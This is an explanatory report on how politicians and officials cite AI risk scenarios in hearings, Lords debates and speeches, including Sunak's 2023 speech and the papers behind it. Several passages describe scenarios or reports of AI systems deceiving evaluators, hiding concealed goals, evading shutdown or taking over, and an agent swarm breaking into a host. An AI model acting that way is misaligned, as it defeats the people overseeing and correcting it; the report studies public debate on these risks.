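# How politicians and officials cite AI scenarios in hearings, debates and speeches

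## What counts as citing an AI scenario, and who decides what is said in a hearing or speech?

Since about 2023, members of the US Congress, British peers and ministers, heads of government and security chiefs have told audiences that AI may escape human control, that it may kill everyone, or that the first country to build the most advanced systems will dominate the rest. Most of these speakers got their scenarios from researchers, company heads, campaigners and film-makers, often through staff, think tanks and advocacy groups. A politician who repeats a scenario may believe it, find it useful, or simply be reading out what an aide wrote. Telling these cases apart requires agreed terms and some knowledge of how official remarks are prepared.

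### Scenarios, forecasts and the words for advanced AI

An AI scenario is an account of how AI might develop and what would follow. It can be a long story with dates, a one-sentence warning, or a set of alternative futures. A scenario need not contain a forecast, which is a statement of how likely something is or when it will happen.

Speakers tend to present scenarios and forecasts together. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, opened a short debate on AI in the House of Lords. According to Hansard (2026), the official report of the UK Parliament, Fairfax described a scenario in which companies race to build machines that would not let anyone switch them off. Fairfax added two forecasts, saying that such machines might exist by 2030 and that the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. Researchers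 call a personal estimate of the second kind a p(doom). A listener can accept the scenario but dispute the date. Baroness Cass did so a few minutes later, agreeing with nearly everything Fairfax had said but doubting that there were five years left to act.

Three more terms come up often. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

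Officials use these words loosely. At a hearing in June 2025, recorded in the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, defined AGI as "AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities and can take action without human intervention". That definition extends AGI towards superintelligence and adds the ability to act independently, which a machine could lack while still matching people at intellectual work. In the Lords debate, Viscount Camrose, speaking from the Conservative front bench, complained that governments, companies and researchers mean a huge variety of things by AGI. Two politicians who both warn of "AGI" may therefore have quite different futures in mind, so it is safer to go by the events a speaker describes than by the label.

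### Named citations, unnamed borrowings and fiction

Suppose an imaginary Larkfield Institute has published a report called *Two Summers*, in which an AI system copies itself beyond anyone's reach by 2031. A senator who says, "The Larkfield Institute's *Two Summers* shows how we could lose control of these systems by 2031," is making a named citation, which identifies the document, person or statement that the scenario comes from. If the senator says, "We may have two summers left before these machines are out of reach," and mentions no source, that is an unnamed borrowing. The senator could also make an allusion to fiction instead of using the report: "We have all seen the film where the computer locks the doors."

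Some citations are harder to classify. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chaired the June 2025 hearing, called AI the space race of the 21st century and prefaced the comparison with "As many have said". He acknowledged borrowing the idea but named nobody, so this is an unnamed borrowing of the race narrative (the account in which the first country to build the most advanced AI gains lasting dominance). Fairfax quoted the extinction statement, a sentence the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023, and credited it to Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads without giving its title or publisher. Anyone could find the source from the exact quotation and the description of the signatories, so it makes sense to count it as named.

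Allusions to fiction need their own class because they name a source, often a famous one, that is not evidence about AI. Krishnamoorthi played the committee a clip from *The Matrix* and called its machine army a form of AGI. Fairfax recommended *Ex Machina*. Citing a film lets a speaker use a picture the audience already knows without having to defend the film's assumptions.

Politicians can cite a scenario without endorsing it. Baroness Bennett, a Green peer, brought up AGI in the Lords debate mainly to say that there was a great deal of hype about it. Camrose said he was "somewhat unwillingly" quoting Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI will rule the world.

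### Before and during a congressional hearing

A congressional committee hears only the people it invites. According to *Hearings in the House of Representatives*, a 2006 guide by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's own research staff, the chair generally controls the schedule, staff look for candidates and often interview them, and the chair sends the invitation. Some committees try to cover every reasonable point of view, while others invite witnesses from one side only. Under the current rules, described in the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings*, if most of the minority party's members ask before the hearing ends, they may choose witnesses for at least one day of it. The majority still controls the scheduling and logistics (Congressional Research Service, 2025), and in practice the minority often bargains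 informally for a witness instead.

The choice of witnesses determines much of what a committee hears about the future. The June 2025 panel consisted of Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defence think tank, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Mahnken spoke of a long technological competition with China whose course nobody could predict. Beall said there were two races, one with China for commercial and military advantage and another towards superintelligence, which he described as humanity against time. If someone else had testified in Beall's place, the race towards superintelligence might not have come up in the opening testimony.

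Members have help preparing what they say in hearings. Committee staff often assemble briefing books, and the 2006 guide lists what may go into them: press articles, academic studies, agency reports, summaries of testimony, and questions or talking points for members to use in opening statements and in examining witnesses. Analysts at the Congressional Research Service can also suggest witnesses and draft questions. Universities, policy institutes, trade associations and interest groups offer data and analysis, and fellows from outside programmes sometimes work on the committee's staff. Practice is much the same in the Senate, where committee staff often draft senators' questions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026).

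Witnesses generally file written testimony in advance, at least a day ahead in the Senate, and then summarise it aloud. Committees want the text early partly so that staff can write questions based on it. Staff and witnesses sometimes also discuss the expected questions beforehand. When a member asks about a scenario and the witness describes it, both may well have prepared for the exchange.

Some of what is said in a hearing is improvised, though, and one speaker's mention of a scenario can prompt another within minutes. Krishnamoorthi, the ranking member, mentioned a press report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted a bunker built before the release of AGI. Beall, testifying soon afterwards, referred to his remark while arguing that Congress should pay attention when the designers of these systems buy bunkers.

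House rules give each committee member five minutes to question each witness, until everyone who wants a turn has had one. The Senate has no chamber-wide rule like this, but several of its committees have set their own limits. Five minutes leaves little time to discuss the assumptions behind a forecast, and probably favours warnings that fit into a sentence. Members can send written questions after the hearing, and the committee may print the answers with the transcript, so a search of the spoken exchanges alone will miss some citations.

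Disclosure rules help only a little in tracing where a scenario came from. A non-governmental witness before a House committee must supply a CV and disclose related federal grants and foreign-government payments from the past 36 months. The witness must also disclose any post as director, officer or adviser of an organisation with an interest in the subject, but need not disclose grants from domestic foundations. Members do not have to say who wrote their questions.

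### A question for short debate in the Lords

Fairfax's debate was a question for short debate, in which a peer puts a question to the government, other peers speak, and a minister replies. No vote follows, and the questioner has no right of reply. The House of Lords' *Statements, questions and motions*, a chapter of its procedural handbook, explains that staff draw the questions from a ballot every five sitting weeks and that a member may ask only one in a calendar year. The Chief Whip, Kennedy, describes in *Lords Speaker's Lists* how the government whips' office manages the list of speakers.

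The wording of the question gets more scrutiny than the speeches do. Questions should be neutral, contain no opinion or argument, and state facts only where the request for information needs them. Clerks advise on the drafting but cannot refuse a question. Fairfax put the scenario in the question itself by quoting a warning from Ken McCallum, the head of the security service MI5, about autonomous AI systems that may evade human control. The named citation was therefore on the order paper before anyone spoke, and the minister's officials had time to prepare an answer to it.

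Time is even shorter in the Lords than in Washington. Under the handbook chapter, the questioner gets ten minutes, the minister gets twelve, and the other speakers share the rest equally. In September 2025, the Lords agreed to give backbench and opposition speakers more of the time (Hansard, 2025). Fairfax spoke for about five minutes in January, and the eleven peers who followed had roughly three each, according to the time stamps in the official report. In another short debate, a whip asked backbenchers to keep to two minutes, according to Hansard's *Arrangement of Business* (2025).

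Peers have no large staff to write for them, so they rely partly on outside briefings. Fairfax thanked ControlAI, a campaign group, for its support in preparing the speech. Baroness Ritchie credited the group's policy advisers for her understanding that no technical solution was in sight. Baroness Browning quoted a briefing from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, and Camrose mentioned notes from the Lords Library. Baroness Cass said that she could discard some of her quotations because the House had already heard them. The speakers had evidently drawn on the same small stock of material, though it is unclear from her remark whether it came from a campaign group, the Library or the newspapers.

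The government chooses which minister replies, and here it sent Lord Leong, a whip. The Institute for Government's *Supporting Lords ministers* explains that ministers in the Lords are typically junior, generally cannot appoint their own political advisers, and must answer for all of a department's work, so they rely heavily on the civil servants in their private office. Leong said he would set out the government's position, and most of what followed reads like a departmental brief: the number of models tested, the size of a research fund, a list of international forums. He said MI5's warning was about responsibility, not "panic or science fiction scenarios". He began a sentence with "Personally" only at the end, when Baroness Kidron pressed him and he replied that a single AI bill covering everything would be very difficult. He then promised to write to her. Such a letter can contain the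 fullest statement of policy in the exchange, and Leong had said at the outset that he would place copies of his letters in the Library.

### Drafting and clearing a leader's speech

Far less of the work on a leader's speech happens in public. In Britain, civil servants routinely draft speeches for ministers, and *Working with Ministers* (Jary and Bryant-Smith, 2015), a handbook for officials, has a chapter on this alongside those on briefings, letters and parliamentary answers. Prime ministers and presidents also employ speechwriters. Typically a writer prepares a draft from policy papers, the departments concerned check its facts and look for promises the government has not agreed to make, and close advisers and the leader revise it again. In the White House, the staff secretary's office circulates the draft for comment. A scenario can enter at any of these stages, whether from an official's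 paper or because the leader insists on it, and the finished text does not show which.

Officials may need permission to speak in public. The British government told the Lords in July 2025 that it approves civil servants' public activity case by case, according to Hansard (2025). Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, objected that senior officials who had to clear everything with ministers would become puppets. The minister, Baroness Anderson, replied that no guidance stopped them from speaking to their own staff. If ministers approved an official's warning about AI, that shows they found it acceptable but doesn't show they asked for it.

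### Transcripts as evidence

A transcript is good evidence of what someone said, when and before whom. House committees must keep a substantially verbatim record, and speakers may authorise only technical, grammatical and typographical corrections. Hansard's editors remove repetitions and obvious slips. The British government's website labels some speeches as transcripts of the speech as delivered and others as original scripts that may differ from what the speaker said.

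Exact wording is worth checking. Fairfax's written question quoted McCallum on "potential future risks", but in the speech the quotation began at "risks". Transcripts also have gaps and errors. In the June 2025 text, Beall warns of uncontrollable systems that "appear eminent", and the only record of the *Matrix* clip is a note that the committee saw a video. The intended audience can be unclear too. That transcript lists 16 members as present, but committees often hold hearings partly for publicity, and the people a member most wants to reach may be watching at home.

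It is usually hard to tell who wrote a speaker's words. Fairfax and Ritchie chose to credit ControlAI, but a peer who credits nobody may have had just as much help, or none. It is even harder to tell whether speakers believe what they say, since a convinced speaker and an indifferent one can read out the same sentence.

Closed meetings leave a much smaller public record. A House committee can vote to shut the public out when disclosure would endanger national security, and it must vote again, with a majority of its members present, to release the testimony. Senate committees must normally post a transcript or recording within 21 business days, but not for a closed session. These rules don't cover private briefings or invitation-only forums, such as those that Senator Chuck Schumer held on AI in 2023. The public learns about them from leaks and from statements that participants chose to release,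 and the people who provide either have reasons to pick one remark over another.

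## Which government papers lay behind Rishi Sunak's October 2023 speech on AI risk?

In the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), given at the Royal Society in London on 26 October, Rishi Sunak said the British government had taken the "highly unusual step" of publishing its own analysis of the risks. Readers can therefore compare his warning with the papers behind it and see how they differ.

### The papers and their dates

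The main document was the UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit that Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park the following week. "Frontier AI" was the government's term for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the time. The paper covers harms to society, deliberate misuse and loss of control.

The discussion paper came with two annexes. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which supports the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), which looks ahead to 2030. The other, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, is a much shorter assessment based partly on intelligence. The discussion paper and Annex A both carry notices that they are not government policy.

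The government's website dates the discussion paper to 25 October, while the press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023), dates it to the day of the speech, so outsiders had at most a day to read the analysis before Sunak summarised it. Annex A of the paper contains short versions of the scenarios, with a fuller report to follow "shortly". That report, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2024), is dated January 2024, but the government didn't add it to the website until 28 April 2025, when Sunak was no longer prime minister.

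The papers probably did not give Sunak the idea of speaking about catastrophe. GO-Science gathered its evidence between April and September 2023, but the subject had reached Downing Street by May, when Sunak received the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together, as Perrigo (2025) recounts in *Ground zero for AI safety*. Sunak announced the summit in June. Ministers may have seen early findings, but officials finished the analysis after Sunak had chosen the topic. By its own description, the discussion paper "focuses on evidence for risks".

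### How GO-Science built the five scenarios

GO-Science first used desk research and workshops to list 27 uncertainties, from the supply of computing power to the level of global conflict. Staff grouped them under five headings: what AI can do, who owns it and has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how far countries cooperate. For each heading, they described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. For capability, one outcome was an early AGI that could improve itself and set its own goals, and the other was gradual progress in systems that answer requests under human oversight.

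Two outcomes under each of five headings give 2⁵, or 32, combinations. GO-Science used a technique called morphological analysis to narrow these down, comparing every outcome with every other and discarding combinations that made no sense. A single impossible pair rules out eight combinations, because the other three headings can still vary in 2³ ways. Thirteen combinations remained. Experts then voted for those they found sufficiently diverse and interesting, and staff wrote up the final five as stories, restoring some of the detail that the two-way choices had removed. The full report scores each story from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

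| Scenario | The world in 2030 | Capability | Open access | Safety | Use | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable advanced AI | Open-source developers release autonomous agents that cause accidents and help attackers | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| AI disrupts the workforce | Narrow systems owned by large firms replace workers, and the public turns against them | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
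| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems feed fraud, voice cloning and political interference | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a knife edge | A company sells what it calls an AGI, and nobody can test it fully | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| AI disappoints | Progress slows, investors leave and most people are indifferent | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

More than 50 experts contributed to Annex A, including over 30 from industry and academia who contributed to the scenarios. More than 70 experts contributed to the two reports overall. GO-Science admitted that it had worked quickly and so might have missed some evidence or points of view.

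GO-Science gave none of the five scenarios a probability. It stated that scenarios are not predictions, and the experts who voted on which to include chose for variety rather than likelihood. The five troubled futures are not evidence that trouble is likely, because GO-Science left out any new action by the British government so that officials could test policies against each scenario. It also left out any largely benign future, because most of the experts thought that intervention would be necessary.

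Other parts of Annex A do contain forecasts. The experts guessed that AGI would arrive as early as 2025, as late as 2070, or never, though GO-Science said that this was not a representative survey. Earlier surveys had estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI by dates ranging from 2040 to 2068. Annex A gives no numerical estimate of existential risk, meaning human extinction or the collapse of society. It says there was too little evidence to rule the risk out, and reports that many experts thought it "highly unlikely".

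At the end of Annex A, GO-Science printed the scale that British intelligence analysts use to turn words into percentages. On it, "highly unlikely", the phrase used in the summary, means 10% to 20%, an alarming figure for the end of civilisation, while "remote chance" means 5% or less. GO-Science probably did not mean the scale to apply, because the body of the paper expresses the same opinion as "very low likelihood". Still, an official who knew the scale and read only the summary could have thought the paper put the risk at 10% to 20%.

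GO-Science also hired a research company to test the scenarios with members of the public. Participants put safety above capability and found the risks easier to imagine than the benefits.

According to GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, departments have widely used the 2023 scenarios to test policies. The update replaced them with five new ones, again without likelihoods. In the most extreme, "Take-Off", AI systems with concealed goals gain significant control over critical systems. The 2023 scenarios went no further than a machine that testers could not be sure about.

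### The speech beside the papers

Sunak never mentioned the 2030 scenarios. He warned of four dangers in the speech, and each has a counterpart in the papers.

| What Sunak said | Counterpart in the papers | Qualification Sunak left out |
|---|---|---|
| AI could make it "easier to build chemical or biological weapons" | Annex B: generative AI can assemble knowledge for such attacks | Attackers still need parts, equipment and practical skill. The discussion paper adds that nobody had shown that AI helps more than a web search |
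| Terrorists could "spread fear and destruction on an even greater scale" | Annex B: AI could help with propaganda, recruitment, funding, weapons and planning | Until 2025, dependence on physical supplies would almost certainly still impede sophisticated attacks |
| Criminals could use AI for cyber-attacks, disinformation, fraud or child sexual abuse | Annex B: criminals will adopt AI for scams, ransomware, voice cloning and abuse images | AI was unlikely to automate hacking fully by 2025 |
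| "humanity could lose control of AI completely" | Discussion paper: some experts fear that advanced AI will seek influence, with catastrophic results | AI systems in 2023 lacked the necessary abilities, and some experts doubted that any system would acquire them |

Annex B rated digital threats such as cybercrime and hacking as the most likely by 2025 and the most damaging, but Sunak's list began with weapons and terrorism and put criminals third.

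Sunak put loss of control last among the four dangers he described. Annex B, the intelligence community's assessment, stops at 2025 and contains no superintelligence scenario. On AGI, it notes only that experts disagree on whether generative AI is a step towards it. But a listener could easily have concluded that British intelligence had warned of superintelligence, because Sunak told the audience that the published analysis included an assessment by the intelligence community, said that "these reports provide a stark warning", and then went through all four dangers.

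The closest match is the "knife edge" story in Annex A, though Sunak mentioned superintelligence without telling the story. In it, evaluators suspect that the new system knows when they are testing it and may be hiding things. They also worry that it could rewrite its own code, which some researchers think might set off the uncontrolled development of a superintelligence. The story still scores 4 out of 5 for safety, because the danger comes from a careful company whose tests are no longer adequate.

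Sunak also left out how an AI system could come to threaten humanity. GO-Science explained that it would have to gain control of something like weapons or financial systems, defeat the countermeasures and avoid being switched off. *Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI*, the discussion paper, also described a slower route, in which people hand over more and more decisions because machines are cheaper or better, until taking them back is too difficult. This could happen without any machine seeking power. Sunak did not mention this route either.

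Sunak was, if anything, more reassuring than his officials about the likelihood of losing control of AI. He placed it among "the most unlikely but extreme cases", told people not to lose sleep over it, and said that some experts think it will never happen. The discussion paper says that many experts consider the likelihood very low, while many others consider loss of control a real possibility. Sunak adopted the sceptics' estimate. He then quoted the extinction statement, which Annex A lists among its references, and argued that the consequences would be serious enough to justify acting anyway. He hedged heavily about this danger, the most speculative one in the speech, but hardly at all about the nearer ones.

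Sunak also argued that when so many of the biggest developers warn of these risks, leaders have a responsibility to take them seriously. GO-Science had been warier of such testimony. It wrote in Annex A that many of those who say AGI is imminent have a commercial interest in it, and that companies need investors to believe in the power of their models. Sunak did say that developers should not mark their own homework, but he was talking about safety tests and did not apply the same caution to their forecasts.

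Sunak left out the workforce scenario. He mentioned jobs only as something that AI would create, and praised a start-up for "revolutionising the legal profession" by writing contracts. According to the discussion paper, legal work is among the sectors most exposed to disruption, along with finance and IT. He also didn't mention the possibility that AI might disappoint, or the danger that the paper called the overarching one, a loss of trust that would deny people the benefits of the technology.

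News reports simplified the speech further. LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023) opened with the risk of extinction, while Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* opened with the assurance that the risks were serious but nothing to lose sleep over. Both reported parts of the speech fairly, but someone who read only one would have had a very different idea of what the prime minister believed from someone who read only the other.

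### The dispute over Sunak's advisers

Sunak's sources of advice were already controversial before the speech. On 14 September 2023, six weeks earlier, Politico Europe published Laurie Clarke's *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*. "Doomers" is an unfriendly name for people who think that AI may well kill everyone. Many of them are connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, cites Clarke's investigation in *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* to support its argument that existential fears in 2023 often drew attention away from the material harms of corporate control over AI and from enforcing existing laws.

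Some facts fit the complaint. Ian Hogarth, the investor Sunak had chosen to chair a new £100 million AI taskforce, had published an essay in the *Financial Times* that April calling for a slower race to "God-like AI". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026). In Annex A, GO-Science thanked seven people from Google DeepMind, including Hassabis, and one each from OpenAI and Anthropic.

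But the same acknowledgements include academics such as Jack Stilgoe and Shannon Vallor, who have criticised the attention given to existential risk, as well as officials from the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and more than a dozen other public bodies. The panel that reviewed the discussion paper included both Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, researchers who worry about losing control of AI, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for debunking exaggerated claims about it. GO-Science even made the critics' main point, that it would be inefficient to focus on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones.

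Lionel Tarassenko, an engineer whom GO-Science had consulted, objected publicly on the day of the speech. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), he said that extrapolation often gives results no better than random, and doubted that much could be gained by thinking about the long term. In the Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, Gill acknowledged complaints about the summit's narrow guest list and doom-laden focus, but thought Sunak deserved credit for trying to lead on an important problem.

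The papers do not support the charge that officials heard only from doomers. The charge is more plausible for the smaller circle with access to the prime minister, where company heads were prominent, but there is little public record of those conversations. Such access also served more than one message, as the New Statesman reports that Hassabis was also the guest at the November 2024 cabinet meeting where Keir Starmer's government agreed its commitment to AI.

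### From the speech to the Bletchley Declaration

Although Sunak talked about extinction in the speech, he announced no new law. He said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Instead, he announced the world's first AI Safety Institute, which would test new models for everything from bias and misinformation to "the most extreme risks of all". The institute would depend on companies that had agreed to give the government privileged access to their models. Sunak also promised more money for AI, including a further £100 million for using it against previously incurable diseases.

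The government turned Hogarth's taskforce into the institute that November. Starmer's government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute still describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI.

Sunak also wanted a global panel of experts, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to publish a "State of AI Science" report. It appeared as the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Bengio chaired the work of 100 experts, with an advisory panel from 30 countries and several international bodies, and a second edition followed in 2026, as Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* reports.

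Sunak also wanted other countries to join a statement on the nature of the risks. A week before the speech, Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*, reported that he was urging other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". He largely succeeded, as on 1 November the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed the Bletchley Declaration, which refers to the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, called the summit a major diplomatic breakthrough.

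The declaration borrows the British papers' definition of frontier AI almost word for word and names the same two sources of danger, misuse and loss of control, though it calls the second "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Its examples are cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. Governments also added human rights, fairness, privacy and bias, most of which Sunak had passed over. They left out extinction, superintelligence and the comparison with nuclear war, and gave no estimate of how likely any of the harms were. Sunak was less restrained when the summit closed. He said its achievements would "tip the balance in favor of humanity", as Kinnard (2023) reported in *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*.

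## Which leaders have cited AI extinction warnings, and which have rejected them?

The heads of the United Nations and the European Commission had already used the extinction statement to support their own proposals when Sunak quoted it in October 2023. Since 2025 the most prominent rejections have come from Washington, where Vice-President JD Vance has been suspicious of such warnings and President Donald Trump has called them a hoax. In November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave a new warning about human control of AI without mentioning extinction.

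### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the statement on 30 May 2023. In a single sentence, the signatories say that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", and they give pandemics and nuclear war as examples. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also signed, as did executives from Microsoft and Google, but none from Meta, as the organisers noted in *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*.

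The organisers deliberately kept the statement short. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told the *New York Times* that a brief statement could unite experts who might disagree on specifics, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*. The preamble stated that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported. The organisers also hoped to widen the range of opinions people could express publicly without seeming extreme.

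*Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) reports that Hendrycks, in an email to a news site, listed several ways AI could cause extinction, including its use to make biological weapons deadlier than natural ones. The one-sentence statement includes none of them, so a reader can't tell whether the signatories feared terrorists using AI or an AI that nobody could switch off.

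The sentence is convenient for politicians because it contains no date that could pass and no percentage that an opponent could dispute. A speaker can quote it without explaining how software would kill people. It recommends only making the danger a priority, so a speaker can follow it with almost any proposal. Its two comparisons also bring to mind institutions that governments already have, such as health agencies and nuclear inspectors.

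The drawback is that the sentence contains no argument. It is persuasive because of who signed it, especially since some of them were building the technology. Leaders who cite it are asking the audience to trust the signatories, while leaders who reject it have to explain why those people signed it.

### Guterres and von der Leyen in 2023

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, cited the experts' warning at a press briefing in New York on 12 June 2023, thirteen days after the statement appeared. According to *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, the UN's text of the briefing, he said alarm bells over generative AI were "loudest from the developers who designed it". He added that scientists and experts had declared AI "an existential threat to humanity on a par with the risk of nuclear war", a stronger claim than the one they had signed. Guterres named neither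 the statement nor its publisher, but Massoud (2023), in *UN chief warns AI threat on par with nuclear war*, linked his remark to it, and the comparison with nuclear war leaves little doubt that he was referring to it.

Guterres followed the warning with several proposals. He said the UN was considering an AI watchdog modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to the Oman Observer's *AI threat similar to nuclear war risk* (2023). But the warning drew attention to a speech that was mostly about a code of conduct against lies and hatred on digital platforms, which he had called the briefing to promote. He soon told reporters that generative AI must not distract them from the damage digital technology was already doing.

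He returned to the subject on 18 July, when the Security Council held its first debate on AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) told the council that AI's own creators had warned of catastrophic and existential risks. This time he welcomed calls for a new UN body and asked governments to agree by 2026 on a treaty banning weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. The UN had backed such a treaty for years, but it addresses deliberate military use of AI, whereas many signatories of the extinction warnings were worried about machines doing things that nobody intended.

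Guterres could only set up something more modest. On 26 October, the day of Sunak's speech, he launched an advisory body on AI. At the press conference, *António Guterres (UN Secretary-General) on launching the Secretary-General's Advisory Body*, he said he had watched himself deliver a speech in flawless Chinese, a language he does not speak. The body could publish recommendations but had no power to inspect anyone. The scientific panel that the UN General Assembly agreed to set up in August 2025 has no inspectors either.

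Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her annual State of the Union speech to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023, crediting it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts" (von der Leyen, 2023, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). ANSA (2023) reported that she wanted a global panel of scientists, technology companies and independent experts, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Sunak proposed a similar panel six weeks later.

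Two other proposals in the speech had less to do with extinction. Mangin reports in *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming initiative* that von der Leyen asked for rapid adoption of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The Commission had proposed it in April 2021, two years before the statement. She also offered AI start-ups faster access to European supercomputers (Newsio, 2023), which would help them build more powerful models. The offer makes sense for a leader who regarded extinction as one concern among several, including the competitiveness of European companies, though someone who thought that AI might soon kill everyone would probably want to know which start-ups would get access and for what.

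Her later use of forecasts supports that reading. In May 2025 von der Leyen told a conference on the EU budget that the Commission had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, but now expected it the following year. She used the forecast to argue for a budget flexible enough to cope with changes that nobody could foresee, rather than for stricter safety rules.

### Vance in Paris and on "AI 2027"

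US Vice President JD Vance told heads of government and company executives at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety."

Vance argued that heavy regulation could kill an industry just as it was taking off, and that when a large established company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. He supported light regulation at home and pressed European governments to relax rules that affect American technology companies. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration.

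The suspicion of large companies is reasonable up to a point, since they can afford lawyers and compliance staff more easily than smaller rivals can. GO-Science made a similar point about commercial motives in 2023. But commercial motives don't explain why Hinton and Bengio signed the extinction statement, since neither had an AI company to protect. A company can also have a selfish reason for giving a correct warning.

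Vance was less dismissive in a May 2025 podcast interview with Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist. He said he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on", meaning "AI 2027", a scenario published that April by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several co-authors. Vance didn't give the title, but Kokotajlo had just appeared on the podcast and regular listeners could identify the paper, so this counts as a named citation.

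"AI 2027" tells a story in dated episodes. An American company uses its AI systems to automate AI research, progress speeds up, and a Chinese rival follows a few months behind. Researchers then find evidence that the newest system is deceiving them, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the people in charge carry on because China is so close, and superintelligent machines eventually kill almost everyone. In the other, they slow down long enough to build systems they can check, and humanity survives, though a small group ends up with enormous power.

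When Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said that he did not know. He worried that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans could find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Very similar reasoning leads to disaster in the first ending of the paper he had read. Vance did not say whether he found that story implausible, or found it plausible but thought the danger from China was worse.

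He also said that the American government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI, but that the Catholic Church was. These remarks did not commit the administration to anything. The day after the interview appeared, the House of Representatives passed an administration-backed budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate later removed the provision.

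### Trump's "hoax" and his guardrails

Trump's fiercest rejection came after far more specific warnings than the extinction statement. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay asking for slower development. He pointed to AI's growing ability to build its own successors, and to a July attack in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He worried that such a swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months. Altman agreed, and wrote that no amount of American competitive pressure "should justify recklessness", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

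Trump's first response was fairly mild. Ingham (2026), in *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits*, reported on the Sunday that he had rejected a slowdown but said guardrails could be added. On the Monday he published six posts on his social network, Truth Social. He wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX". He called himself the "Hoax Buster" and compared the warnings with the investigation into his campaign's links to Russia and with what he called the global warming scam, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026).

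He claimed that China was the only country happy about the campaign against AI and data centres, and that a slowdown would squander America's lead. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He also argued that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, which he said America had.

The question about bankruptcy is hard to reconcile with Vance's remarks in Paris. Vance suspected that companies ask for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors, while Trump thought the rules would ruin those companies and treated their request as a sign that something was wrong. If Trump is right about the cost, the warnings become more credible, because people seldom ask for rules that would ruin them without a serious reason. Amodei and Altman were asking for something costlier than the 2023 signatories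 had asked for, although rules that also bind their rivals would cost them less than slowing down alone.

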